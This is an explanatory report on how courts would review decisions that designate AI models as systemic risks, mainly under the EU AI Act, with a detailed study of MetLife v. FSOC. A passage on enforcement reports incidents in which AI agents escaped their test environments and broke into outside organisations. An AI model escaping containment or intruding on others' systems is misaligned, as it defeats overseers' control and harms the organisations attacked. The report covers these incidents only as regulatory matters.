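# Court review of decisions that designate AI models as systemic risks

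## What is designated, by whom, and which courts review it

Designation is a formal decision that places a named company, product or service in a class with stricter duties. Governments have long designated banks and insurers whose failure could damage the wider economy, and more recently the largest online platforms. The European Union's AI Act extended designation to artificial intelligence in 2024. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designate an AI model that presents "systemic risk", which roughly means that its capabilities could lead to large-scale harm. The Commission's *General FAQ* on such models lists what the company behind the model must then do: evaluate it, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

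An authority that designates an AI model as a systemic risk is usually trying to prevent harm that has not happened yet, so its decision rests on a prediction. The company can challenge the designation in court. The judges review whether the authority had the legal power to act, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its reasoning is coherent given the evidence it had. They don't decide for themselves whether a model will help somebody build a weapon, because they are no better able to predict that than the authority was. How strictly they review the decision determines how much an authority has to prove and document before it designates a model.

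### Three forecasts in one decision

"This model is dangerous" bundles together several predictions that need different evidence.

Designation depends partly on what the model can do, or will be able to do once people are using it. Test results and the amount of computation used in training are evidence of this, but neither settles it. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the preamble of an EU law, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may only become clear after release.

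The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists some of the ways a model's capabilities could lead to harm. A model could lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, act autonomously in ways its developers fail to control, or spread discrimination or disinformation at scale. Each of these harms involves several steps. In the weapons case, someone must want the weapon, get the model to help despite its safeguards, and obtain materials and laboratory skill that no model supplies.

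The remaining forecast is how likely the harm is and how large it would be. In US disputes over risky financial firms, the estimate of likelihood is called a vulnerability assessment. This estimate is easy to leave out. For example, an evaluator can show that a model answers hard virology questions better than most specialists without learning how many people would misuse the answers, or how many of those would succeed.

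An authority may have excellent evidence of what a model can do and almost none of how likely it is to cause harm, so it matters which of the two the law requires it to forecast. Under Recital 111 in the EU, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. On that reading, the Commission has to establish only capability, because the law itself links capability to harm. An American agency could not rely on such a link unless Congress wrote one into a statute.

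### How a model enters the class under the AI Act

The Act's rules apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Commission's working test, set out in its July 2025 guidelines, is whether a model was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and can generate text, speech, images or video from a prompt.

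Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. Article 3(65), as reproduced in *Article 52* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the Act, defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the value chain, the string of businesses that build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

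The classification applies to a model, a term the European Commission reads broadly. In a second set of answers, the Commission treats every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever name the company sells it under. (The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.) A classification therefore also covers later versions from the same run. The Commission admits that a good boundary between versions is hard to draw at present, and says it chose this one for legal certainty.

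The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those.

A model can enter the systemic-risk category through its capabilities without a decision by any authority. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes.

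The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to make the estimate before a large training run begins, since they reserve computing capacity well ahead. Notification can therefore come before the model is finished.

The provider may attach counter-arguments. Read narrowly, Article 52(2) allows only the argument that the model, despite having the capabilities, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission reads it more broadly and also lets providers argue that the capabilities themselves fall short of those of the most advanced models. *EU AI Act*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes the guidelines on what to send, which includes actual or forecast benchmark results, for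 example from scaling analyses (extrapolations of performance from smaller training runs), and details such as architecture, training data and expected tool use.

A company generally cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safety measures. The Commission holds that mitigations reduce a risk but do not change whether the model presents it, so the company has to show that the model would not pose a systemic risk even without its safeguards. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should have safety duties, since a company could otherwise escape those duties by pointing to the precautions they are meant to secure. It also means that a model can be classified as a systemic risk even when everyone agrees that the remaining risk is acceptable.

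The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them under Article 52(3), so scientific doubt about what a model can do tends to leave it classified as a systemic risk. The provider's duties also apply during the dispute. They end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments. If it rejects them, the duties count from the day the model met the threshold.

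The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. Article 52(1) covers models that present systemic risk but that nobody notified. Article 52(4) is broader and matters most for models below 10^25 FLOP, whose providers have no duty to notify. The Commission may use Article 52(4) on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on the Act. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on enforcement.

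Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account. The wording of the early items is in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, and the rest is in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set;
- (c) the computation used in training, in FLOP or through stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy;
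- (d) the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, covering adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and the tools the model can use;
- (f) high impact on the internal market through reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

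The first five items are direct or indirect evidence of capability, and the last two are about reach. None of the seven concerns the probability of harm. The Commission could therefore follow the list faithfully without assessing vulnerabilities, and could answer a complaint about the omission by pointing to the text. Item (e) has become more important as developers let models act on their own, and the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

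A model's reach is a weaker basis for designation than its capabilities. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and recital 111 refers to significant market impact as an alternative to high capability, but Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a mediocre model because 12,000 European businesses used it, the provider would argue that a risk which doesn't come from frontier capabilities falls outside the definition. No court has ruled on the point, so the Commission would be wise to have capability evidence in the file as well.

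A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for reassessment after six months if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Current use of the EU rules

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission counts later versions as the same model, some new releases may also have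 until then.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Article 52(4), or to have published the list that Article 52(6) calls for. Neither its pages on Articles 51 and 52 nor its FAQ on general-purpose models names a designated model or links to a list. Some unofficial websites claim that particular models have this status, but they cite no Commission decision and deserve little weight. The absence of designations doesn't mean that the class is empty. Any model above 10^25 FLOP enters it automatically, and the companies know who they are even if the public has no official register. (The Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes, but as a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act.)

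Enforcement so far has concerned conduct. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security and external testing, and the other covered copyright and training data. The Commission then asked about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed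 sources who say there is a plan to open formal proceedings against both companies, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

These inquiries could bring the classification rules before a court sooner than a designation would. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU, but it is unclear whether a test run meets either condition. A company facing a fine would have good reason to argue that the Act did not cover its model at the time.

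### The United States

Congress does not appear to have passed any law that creates a class of frontier AI models or lets a federal agency place a named model in one. An agency that wanted to designate a model would have to use a power that Congress granted for another purpose, as the Department of Defense did when it designated Anthropic in 2026.

Several states define the regulated class of models in the statute itself, so no designation is needed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, also uses the 10^26 threshold. Illinois also defines its class in its statute.

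Under these statutes, no official has to find that a particular model is dangerous. The legislature made that prediction for the whole class of models when it chose the computation threshold, so a developer has no agency forecast to challenge. It can dispute whether its model meets the threshold, or challenge the statute itself, for instance on constitutional grounds. A fixed threshold is easier to defend in court but much cruder, because a dangerous model that needed less computation is not covered until the legislature acts.

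### What the courts do

In the EU, a company can ask for the annulment of a Commission decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The General Court hears the case first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law only. The company that receives the decision can sue as of right, while others, such as competitors, must normally show that the decision affects them directly and individually. There are four grounds for annulment: the Commission lacked competence, it broke an essential procedural requirement, it infringed the Treaties or another rule of law, or it misused its powers.

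For complex technical judgments, the EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment". They check that the facts are accurate, that the Commission considered all the relevant information, and that its conclusions follow, but they don't redo the technical assessment. If the company wins, the court annuls the decision and the Commission must comply with the judgment, which can mean deciding again with better reasons. Fines are an exception, because the court may set the amount itself. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so a company that wants interim relief has to request it separately and show urgency.

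Under the AI Act, a provider has about two months from notification to bring an annulment action against a designation, but must wait six months before requesting reassessment. A provider that waits for reassessment therefore loses its chance to challenge the original decision. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are classified automatically, so their providers have no decision to challenge. Their likely way into court is to notify the Commission, submit counter-arguments and challenge the Commission's decision if it rejects them.

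In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets a person harmed by a final agency action sue in federal court. The case usually starts in a district court, and the losing side can appeal to a court of appeals and then to the Supreme Court, if it agrees to hear the case. Some statutes send challenges straight to a court of appeals. Judges review the administrative record, which is the evidence the agency had when it decided, so an agency generally can't justify a poorly supported decision with studies it commissions after being sued.

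Judges decide for themselves whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims. They defer more to the agency's predictions, which they review under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. They check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the evidence to its conclusion. If it did not, the court can set the decision aside, a remedy American lawyers call vacatur, and the agency may then have to start again. In 2016, a federal judge in Washington rescinded the designation of the insurer MetLife.

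## MetLife v. FSOC, step by step

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer, had nearly failed in that crisis, and no federal regulator had been watching the company as a whole. Congress asked FSOC to find companies like AIG, which own no bank but could still bring down the financial system, and to place them under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

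According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016), the Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and the heads of eight other federal financial regulators and an independent member with insurance expertise also vote. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the serving members, including the Secretary. Congress set stricter rules for any company that owned a bank and had more than $50 billion in assets, but it wanted the council to judge other financial companies case by case. The AI Act has a similar split between its 10^25 FLOP presumption and the Commission's power to designate models individually.

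### The section 113 test and the 2012 guidance

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a company on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. The second is that the company's size, interconnectedness or mix of activities could pose that threat, whether or not the company is in distress. FSOC used only the first ground to designate MetLife.

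Congress listed ten factors that FSOC must consider. They include the company's leverage (its debt relative to its own capital), its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, how closely other regulators already watch it, and its reliance on short-term funding. An eleventh item covers any other "risk-related factors" that FSOC considers appropriate.

In April 2012, after public comment, FSOC published guidance that sorted the ten factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could replace the company's services) to assess how the company's distress would affect the wider economy. It would use leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (debts that fall due before the assets behind them can be sold at a good price), and existing regulatory scrutiny to assess how vulnerable the company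 was to distress.

FSOC also defined the threat it was looking for as an impairment of financial markets that "would be sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Congress had written "could", so FSOC's use of "would" set a stricter standard.

The guidance described three channels through which one company's trouble might spread, and FSOC relied on two in the MetLife case. In the exposure channel, firms that lent to or invested in the company lose enough to be materially impaired. In the asset liquidation channel, the company has to sell assets so quickly that prices fall, which hurts other holders of similar assets.

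### How FSOC designated MetLife

MetLife was the largest publicly traded insurer in the United States, with over $900 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised it until 2013 because it owned a bank. FSOC began examining the company shortly after that supervision ended.

FSOC carried out the first two stages internally, and MetLife did not learn that it was under review until it reached the third stage, on 16 July 2013. Over the following months, MetLife met FSOC's staff twelve times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed designating MetLife in September 2014, with a 270-page explanation, and held a hearing in November. On 18 December 2014, it voted 9–1 to designate the company. It had already designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, another insurer.

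FSOC assumed that MetLife was in distress while the financial system was already under strain, and considered what would follow. Investors holding MetLife's debt and guaranteed products could lose money. Lenders and customers could all want their cash back at once. MetLife had lent out about $30 billion of securities for cash and invested the cash in assets that were harder to sell. Customers could also cash in some $50 billion of insurance products with little or no penalty. To pay everyone, MetLife might have to sell assets quickly in a falling market. FSOC concluded that state insurance regulators could not prevent this and that the company's complexity would make a wind-up slow and messy.

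S. Roy Woodall, who held the seat that Congress reserves for an insurance expert, cast the only vote against designating MetLife. According to MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016), he objected that the whole analysis rested on a sudden insolvency "of unprecedented scale, of unexplained causation". Adam Hamm, the nonvoting representative of state insurance commissioners, objected that FSOC had ignored what state regulators can do, such as freezing withdrawals. MetLife sued in January 2015.

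### The point MetLife lost

The case went to Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge in Washington. Congress had allowed her to review only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and then either dismiss the case or rescind the designation. She rescinded it on 30 March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

She first rejected MetLife's claim that FSOC had no power over it (Count I, the first numbered claim in the complaint). FSOC can designate only companies that are "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, which means that at least 85% of their revenue or assets come from or relate to such activities. MetLife argued that its foreign insurance business did not qualify, because the definition refers to insuring "in any State" and to "relevant State law". More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were abroad,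 so it would have fallen below 85% on both measures if that business did not count.

FSOC called the argument disingenuous because MetLife had certified in 2000, when it sought to register with the Federal Reserve as a financial holding company, that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. The judge found that MetLife had dropped one version of the argument and had never put the others to FSOC, so it could not raise them in court. She added that they would have failed anyway because the foreign subsidiaries were at least assets "related to" financial activities, which is enough to meet the asset test.

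So a company can be squarely within an agency's reach and still get its designation thrown out.

### The missing vulnerability assessment

MetLife's Count IV accused FSOC of failing to assess how vulnerable the company was to financial distress. FSOC had assumed distress and studied its effects, even though in 2012 it had reserved three categories for judging a company's vulnerability.

FSOC answered that it had skipped nothing, because it had examined all three categories to assess what would happen once a company was in trouble. It argued that leverage and liquidity affect that outcome because a heavily indebted insurer has to sell more assets, and faster. FSOC denied that either the statute or the guidance required it to estimate the probability of distress, and it distinguished a company's vulnerability to distress from the likelihood of distress.

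In its guidance, FSOC had divided six categories into two groups, one for assessing a company's vulnerability before distress and one for assessing the impact afterwards. In the final determination, it described all six as ways to assess effects, which left the vulnerability group without a separate purpose. The judge found the two positions "undeniably inconsistent". She was also unconvinced by the distinction between vulnerability and likelihood, since FSOC had written in 2012 that highly leveraged and lightly regulated companies were "more likely to be more vulnerable".

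The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is changing position and gives good reasons. It need not convince the court that the new policy is better than the old one. FSOC could not meet even this modest test, because it insisted that it had not changed position. Its lawyer told the judge at oral argument, "Our position has been consistent all the way along."

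At the same hearing, FSOC argued in the alternative that if it had changed its position, it had justified the change by saying that a vulnerability test would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. The judge held that this argument came too late. It also failed because FSOC had written those words about the statute and only turned to the guidance on the next page. In a footnote, she noted that MetLife had relied on the guidance for years in its submissions, and that an agency owes a fuller explanation when people have relied on its old position. She granted Count IV.

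FSOC could have avoided this loss by explaining in December 2014 why it no longer believed anyone could usefully estimate the chance that a large insurer will fail. Its appeal brief later gave good reasons, but a US court judges a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

### Exposures instead of losses

Count VI concerned the size of the threat. FSOC had promised to look for impairment of financial markets severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. MetLife said that FSOC had never established a threat that large.

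In its exposure analysis, FSOC had added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife. For example, it found that holders of $30.6 billion in one kind of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate how much they would lose. MetLife asked FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion to account for collateral, the assets that a lender can keep if the borrower fails to pay. FSOC refused, arguing that lenders who seize collateral tend to sell it, which pushes down prices and hurts other holders of the same assets. On this reasoning, collateral reduces risk through the exposure channel only by increasing it through the asset liquidation channel.

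This argument has some merit, since lenders sold collateral into falling markets in 2008. But Collyer noted that FSOC had quantified neither effect. She reasoned that if collateral really moved the danger from exposures to asset sales, FSOC should have found a threat only through asset sales, but it had claimed a threat through both.

Her broader complaint was that FSOC had not projected what the losses would be, which institutions would have to react, or how the market would destabilise as a result. "Predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions", she wrote, and a list of exposures and assets is not a prediction. FSOC itself had conceded that its exposure figures were not estimates of expected losses.

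She suggested that such an analysis might have belonged under the other ground in section 113, that a company is dangerous because of its size and interconnectedness. Adding up connections is a natural way to show that. But FSOC had relied on the distress ground, so it needed a causal chain from MetLife's distress to severe damage in the markets. Woodall had also said in his dissent that his colleagues should have considered the size and interconnectedness ground.

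MetLife argued in Count VI that FSOC had failed to make the finding the statute requires. The judge granted the count only in part, on the narrower ground that FSOC had again departed from its guidance without acknowledging it. She wrote that either departure was enough to rescind the designation.

### The refusal to consider cost

Count VII concerned the cost of designation to MetLife. The company told FSOC that designation would impose billions of dollars in regulatory costs, and that these could weaken the company and defeat the purpose of designation. FSOC declined to consider this, saying that no law required it to weigh costs against benefits.

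FSOC gave three arguments in court for not considering the cost of designation. First, Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis in neighbouring parts of the Dodd-Frank Act but not in this one. Second, the open-ended eleventh factor covers only "risk-related" matters, and the cost to a company has nothing to do with whether its collapse would endanger the system. Third, the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that would apply to designated insurers, so nobody could say what they would cost.

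The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had held the year before that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must pay some attention to cost. The same word appears in FSOC's eleventh factor, which also requires that a consideration be "risk-related". On that point the judge again relied on FSOC's own guidance, reasoning that if some of the statutory factors assess a company's vulnerability to distress, then a cost that makes the company more vulnerable is risk-related. FSOC had never answered MetLife's argument that the costs would make it more vulnerable. The rules were still unwritten, but FSOC had called cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question until they were ready.

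In *Order*, Collyer (2016) granted MetLife summary judgment on Counts IV and VII and part of Count VI, denied the rest of its motion, and rescinded the designation.

The judge did not rule on several of MetLife's arguments because she did not need to. MetLife had argued that FSOC assumed state regulation would fail, ignored standard methods of risk analysis, and refused to consider regulating risky activities across the insurance industry instead of singling out companies. It had also argued that it never saw the full record during the proceedings, and that the same staff and officials had written the rules, built the case and decided it. The judge did not find that MetLife was safe, or that Congress requires FSOC to estimate how likely a company is to fail. Her reasoning would not have stopped FSOC from designating MetLife again with a better explanation.

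### The case against the ruling

Ten months before the decision, fifteen professors of law and finance supported FSOC in an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to the case). Andrias, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Brief of Professors of Law and Finance as Amici Curiae Supporting Defendant*, relied heavily on the word "could" in the designation provision. Elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had required officials to consider whether something "would" create systemic risk. The professors thought Congress had deliberately set a lower standard for designation. They quoted Representative Paul Kanjorski, who had told the House that designation could reach firms that "currently appear to be well-capitalized and healthy".

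That quotation is a problem for the view that vulnerability should be a condition of designation. A firm that looks healthy would probably pass a vulnerability assessment, and AIG looked healthy to many people until 2008. On appeal, the government also cited another section of the Act, which directs FSOC to require supervision of companies that may pose risks "in the event of their material financial distress or failure". That wording reads as an instruction to assume distress.

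The professors also defended the lack of precise numbers. To forecast the effects of a collapse, a regulator has to guess how millions of people will respond to bad news and to one another's responses. The professors argued that quantitative measures can mislead in such cases and that Congress had not asked for any.

FSOC had done some quantitative analysis. Andrias and colleagues described simulations which suggested that a rapid sale of assets by MetLife could do more harm than a similar sale by any other firm in the country except nine. FSOC had also calculated how many money market funds, which many savers consider as safe as cash, would fall below their standard price of one dollar a share if MetLife's debt lost value. It found that eleven would do so at a 15% loss and sixty-five at a total loss. Collyer mentioned neither exercise in her opinion. They don't show how such losses would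 damage the broader economy, so she might have found them insufficient, but her statement that FSOC refused to undertake the analysis is too strong.

The government appealed in April 2016, and in its opening brief that June it called her reading of the guidance "profoundly mistaken". It mainly argued that FSOC had published the guidance to explain how it would use its discretion, and had stated there that the guidance imposed no duties on any company. FSOC had promised to consider three categories, and nobody disputed that it had considered them in detail. For instance, it had found that MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers. On losses, the government argued that she had asked FSOC to predict the exact course of a future crisis, which nobody can do.

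The Financial Stability Oversight Council's strongest argument was about cost. All ten listed factors help to show what a company's collapse would do to the financial system, and none concerns what regulation would do to the company. The phrase "risk-related factors" is also much narrower than "appropriate and necessary", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in *Michigan*. The judge overcame these points only through her reading of vulnerability. If the appeal court had rejected that reading, her holding on cost would also have lost most of its support in the statute.

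Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, the legislators the Act is named after, sided with FSOC and urged the appeal court to reverse the decision. Former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker did the same, according to Law360's page of headlines on the case, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*.

### The case for the ruling

MetLife replied that the judge had not required FSOC to predict the future, only to follow its own standards. The company also had evidence that FSOC had planned to assess its vulnerability to distress, because FSOC had told state regulators so when it asked them for information about MetLife. This is hard to reconcile with FSOC's claim that it never meant to make that assessment.

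MetLife also answered the objection that crises are unpredictable by pointing out that the Federal Reserve already tests banks against hypothetical recessions. The Fed fixes values for 28 variables, such as unemployment and interest rates, and calculates what each bank would lose. It can do this without predicting the next crisis, as long as it states its assumptions clearly enough for others to check. FSOC wrote that MetLife's failure "could" cause losses, but didn't indicate whether that meant a chance of 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

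MetLife calculated that if it became insolvent, no global systemically important bank (one that regulators list as among the most dangerous if it failed) would lose more than 2% of its equity. It put the largest exposure of any such bank at $3.2 billion, after deducting collateral and expected recoveries. By comparison, JPMorgan Chase had recently paid $13 billion to settle mortgage claims and survived comfortably. MetLife was a party to the case, and its estimates count only direct losses, while FSOC was mostly worried about panic. Still, an agency has to answer evidence of this kind, and MetLife said that FSOC had ignored it.

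MetLife also objected that FSOC had changed the meaning of distress without acknowledging it. FSOC's guidance defined distress as "imminent danger of insolvency", but in the designation FSOC at points assumed that all of MetLife's insurance subsidiaries would fail at the same time. If an agency can always assume more severe distress, it can designate almost any company.

MetLife disclaimed any right to a formal cost-benefit analysis and asked only that FSOC consider whether designation might backfire. It could cite events at two companies as evidence. MetLife's chief executive had warned FSOC at the hearing that the company was studying a break-up, and in January 2016 it announced that it would separate most of its US retail business, partly because of the designation. After FSOC designated GE Capital, General Electric sold most of GE Capital's assets, and FSOC then lifted the designation.

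Whether those events count as costs depends on what designation is for. A supporter of FSOC could say that two very large companies had become smaller and simpler, which is what a regulator worried about their size would want. MetLife could argue that the government had broken up sound businesses without asking whether that made anyone safer. FSOC's decision took no position on this question, so the judge had no reasoning to defer to.

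Academics were divided on the case. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation* (2016), whose lawyers included Jonathan Macey of Yale Law School, asked the appeal court to affirm.

The ruling seems easiest to defend on vulnerability, because the guidance is plain and FSOC made its position worse by denying that it had departed from it. On exposures, the judge was right that adding up exposures does not forecast losses, but she gave FSOC too little credit for the modelling it had done. Of the three holdings, a higher court would have been most likely to reverse the one on cost.

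### How the appeal ended

The appeal ended without a ruling. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard oral argument on 24 October 2016, two weeks before the election that brought in a new administration, but more than a year later it had not decided the case. On 18 January 2018, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and MetLife asked the court to dismiss the appeal with prejudice, which meant that FSOC could not revive it (*Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal*, 2018). Each side paid its own costs.

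The appeal court issued one opinion along the way, in August 2017, which can cause confusion because it came in a separate appeal. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had appealed over whether the sealed parts of the record should become public. The docket on PacerMonitor, a site that tracks court filings, lists the opinion under a separate case number.

The 2016 opinion therefore still stands, but it doesn't bind other judges, even those in the same courthouse. Its influence depends on how persuasive it is and how far it rests on Supreme Court cases, which bind all courts. By that measure, the rule that an agency must admit and explain a change of position is well supported, and the holding on cost is much weaker. FSOC has since revisited its guidance, in 2019, 2023 and 2026.

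### What the case means for an AI designation

An agency designating an AI model would face three questions that FSOC answered badly.

One question for the court is whether the regulator assessed how likely the harm is, if it had said it would. FSOC lost on this point because its own guidance committed it to such an assessment, and the judge did not decide whether the statute alone required one. An AI regulator can therefore create or avoid much of this problem when it publishes its method. If it writes that it will consider "the risk of misuse", a developer will argue that this includes the probability of misuse, and that test results showing what a model can do don't address that probability. The Commission has more freedom here because the EU's Annex XIII has no criterion on probability, as long as the Commission doesn't promise more in its guidelines.

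A court could also ask whether the agency has traced a path from the model's capability to the damage. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge resembles FSOC's gross exposures because it measures what is at stake if everything else goes wrong. A developer's safeguards resemble collateral. The Commission's refusal to count safeguards when it classifies a model closely resembles FSOC's refusal to subtract collateral, except that the Commission announced its position in advance, while FSOC had led MetLife to expect an analysis of real impairment. An American agency would be safer in court if it used explicit scenarios that estimate how many people might try to misuse the model, what skills they already have, how much the model adds, and what stands in their way. The numbers would be rough, but a court could see how the agency got from one step to the next.

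Has the agency considered how designation will affect the developer, and how the developer's response will affect the risk? A company might withdraw a model, delay the release of a safer successor, or move its best safety staff to compliance work. It might also test more carefully, as designation is meant to encourage. FSOC's mistake was to declare these effects irrelevant while MetLife was telling the council, in a confidential hearing, that the company might break itself up.

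## Finding legal authority for a US designation

FSOC designated MetLife under a statute that Congress had written for designating such companies. An agency that designated an AI model today would have no comparable statute, and a court would set aside a designation made without legal authority even if everyone agreed that the model was dangerous.

### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice that lawyers call Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still take the agency's view into account, but only as far as it persuades them.

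Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, and then the best reading of the statute is that the agency decides. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the majority wrote that Congress can do this by expressly letting an agency define a term, by letting it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then has to determine the boundaries of the delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that judges still apply the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard inside those boundaries.

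Commentators disagree about how much room the ruling leaves agencies. According to Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), some thought it had gutted the administrative state, while others noticed that two paragraphs on delegation had preserved a good deal of agency discretion. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson 2026) lists the policing of delegations among the questions the Court left open.

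Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would now play "a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain AI development. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that she probably overstated the danger, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term.

A dispute over electric motors shows what can happen when Congress does not expressly let an agency define a term. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court would decide for itself which side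 had the better definition, unless it found that Congress had implicitly let the department define the term.

Two appeals court decisions show the difference. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit rejected the Federal Communications Commission's classification of broadband as a "telecommunications service", which the commission needed for its net neutrality rules. The judges read the statute themselves and concluded that broadband providers offer an "information service". In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum salary that the department used to decide which managers and professionals are exempt from overtime pay, because Congress had expressly let the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those categories.

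*Mayfield* also suggests a limit on regulating AI by counting FLOP. The judges allowed salary as a stand-in for the kind of work a person does, but added that if a stand-in often gives a different answer from the characteristic Congress chose, the agency has replaced the statutory term instead of defining it. Training computation is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. If a threshold caught many harmless models and missed dangerous ones, a developer could use *Mayfield* to challenge it even under an express delegation.

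### Two invented clauses

Suppose Congress told an agency to regulate "models posing systemic risk" without defining the phrase, and the agency designated a model because it could help people attack computer networks. The developer could argue that systemic risk is a familiar term in finance, where it means the risk that a whole system collapses, and that a tool for criminals is a different problem.

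The court would choose between these readings using the text, the rest of the statute and its history. If it preferred the developer's reading, the agency would lose however good its test results were. Publishing guidance with a broader definition would not solve this, because the court would give that definition only as much weight as its reasoning justified. The court would still defer to the agency on facts, such as how well the model performed in tests. The agency could also argue that "systemic risk" is a flexible phrase, like "appropriate", that it has discretion to define. The court might accept that argument, but the agency could not count on it.

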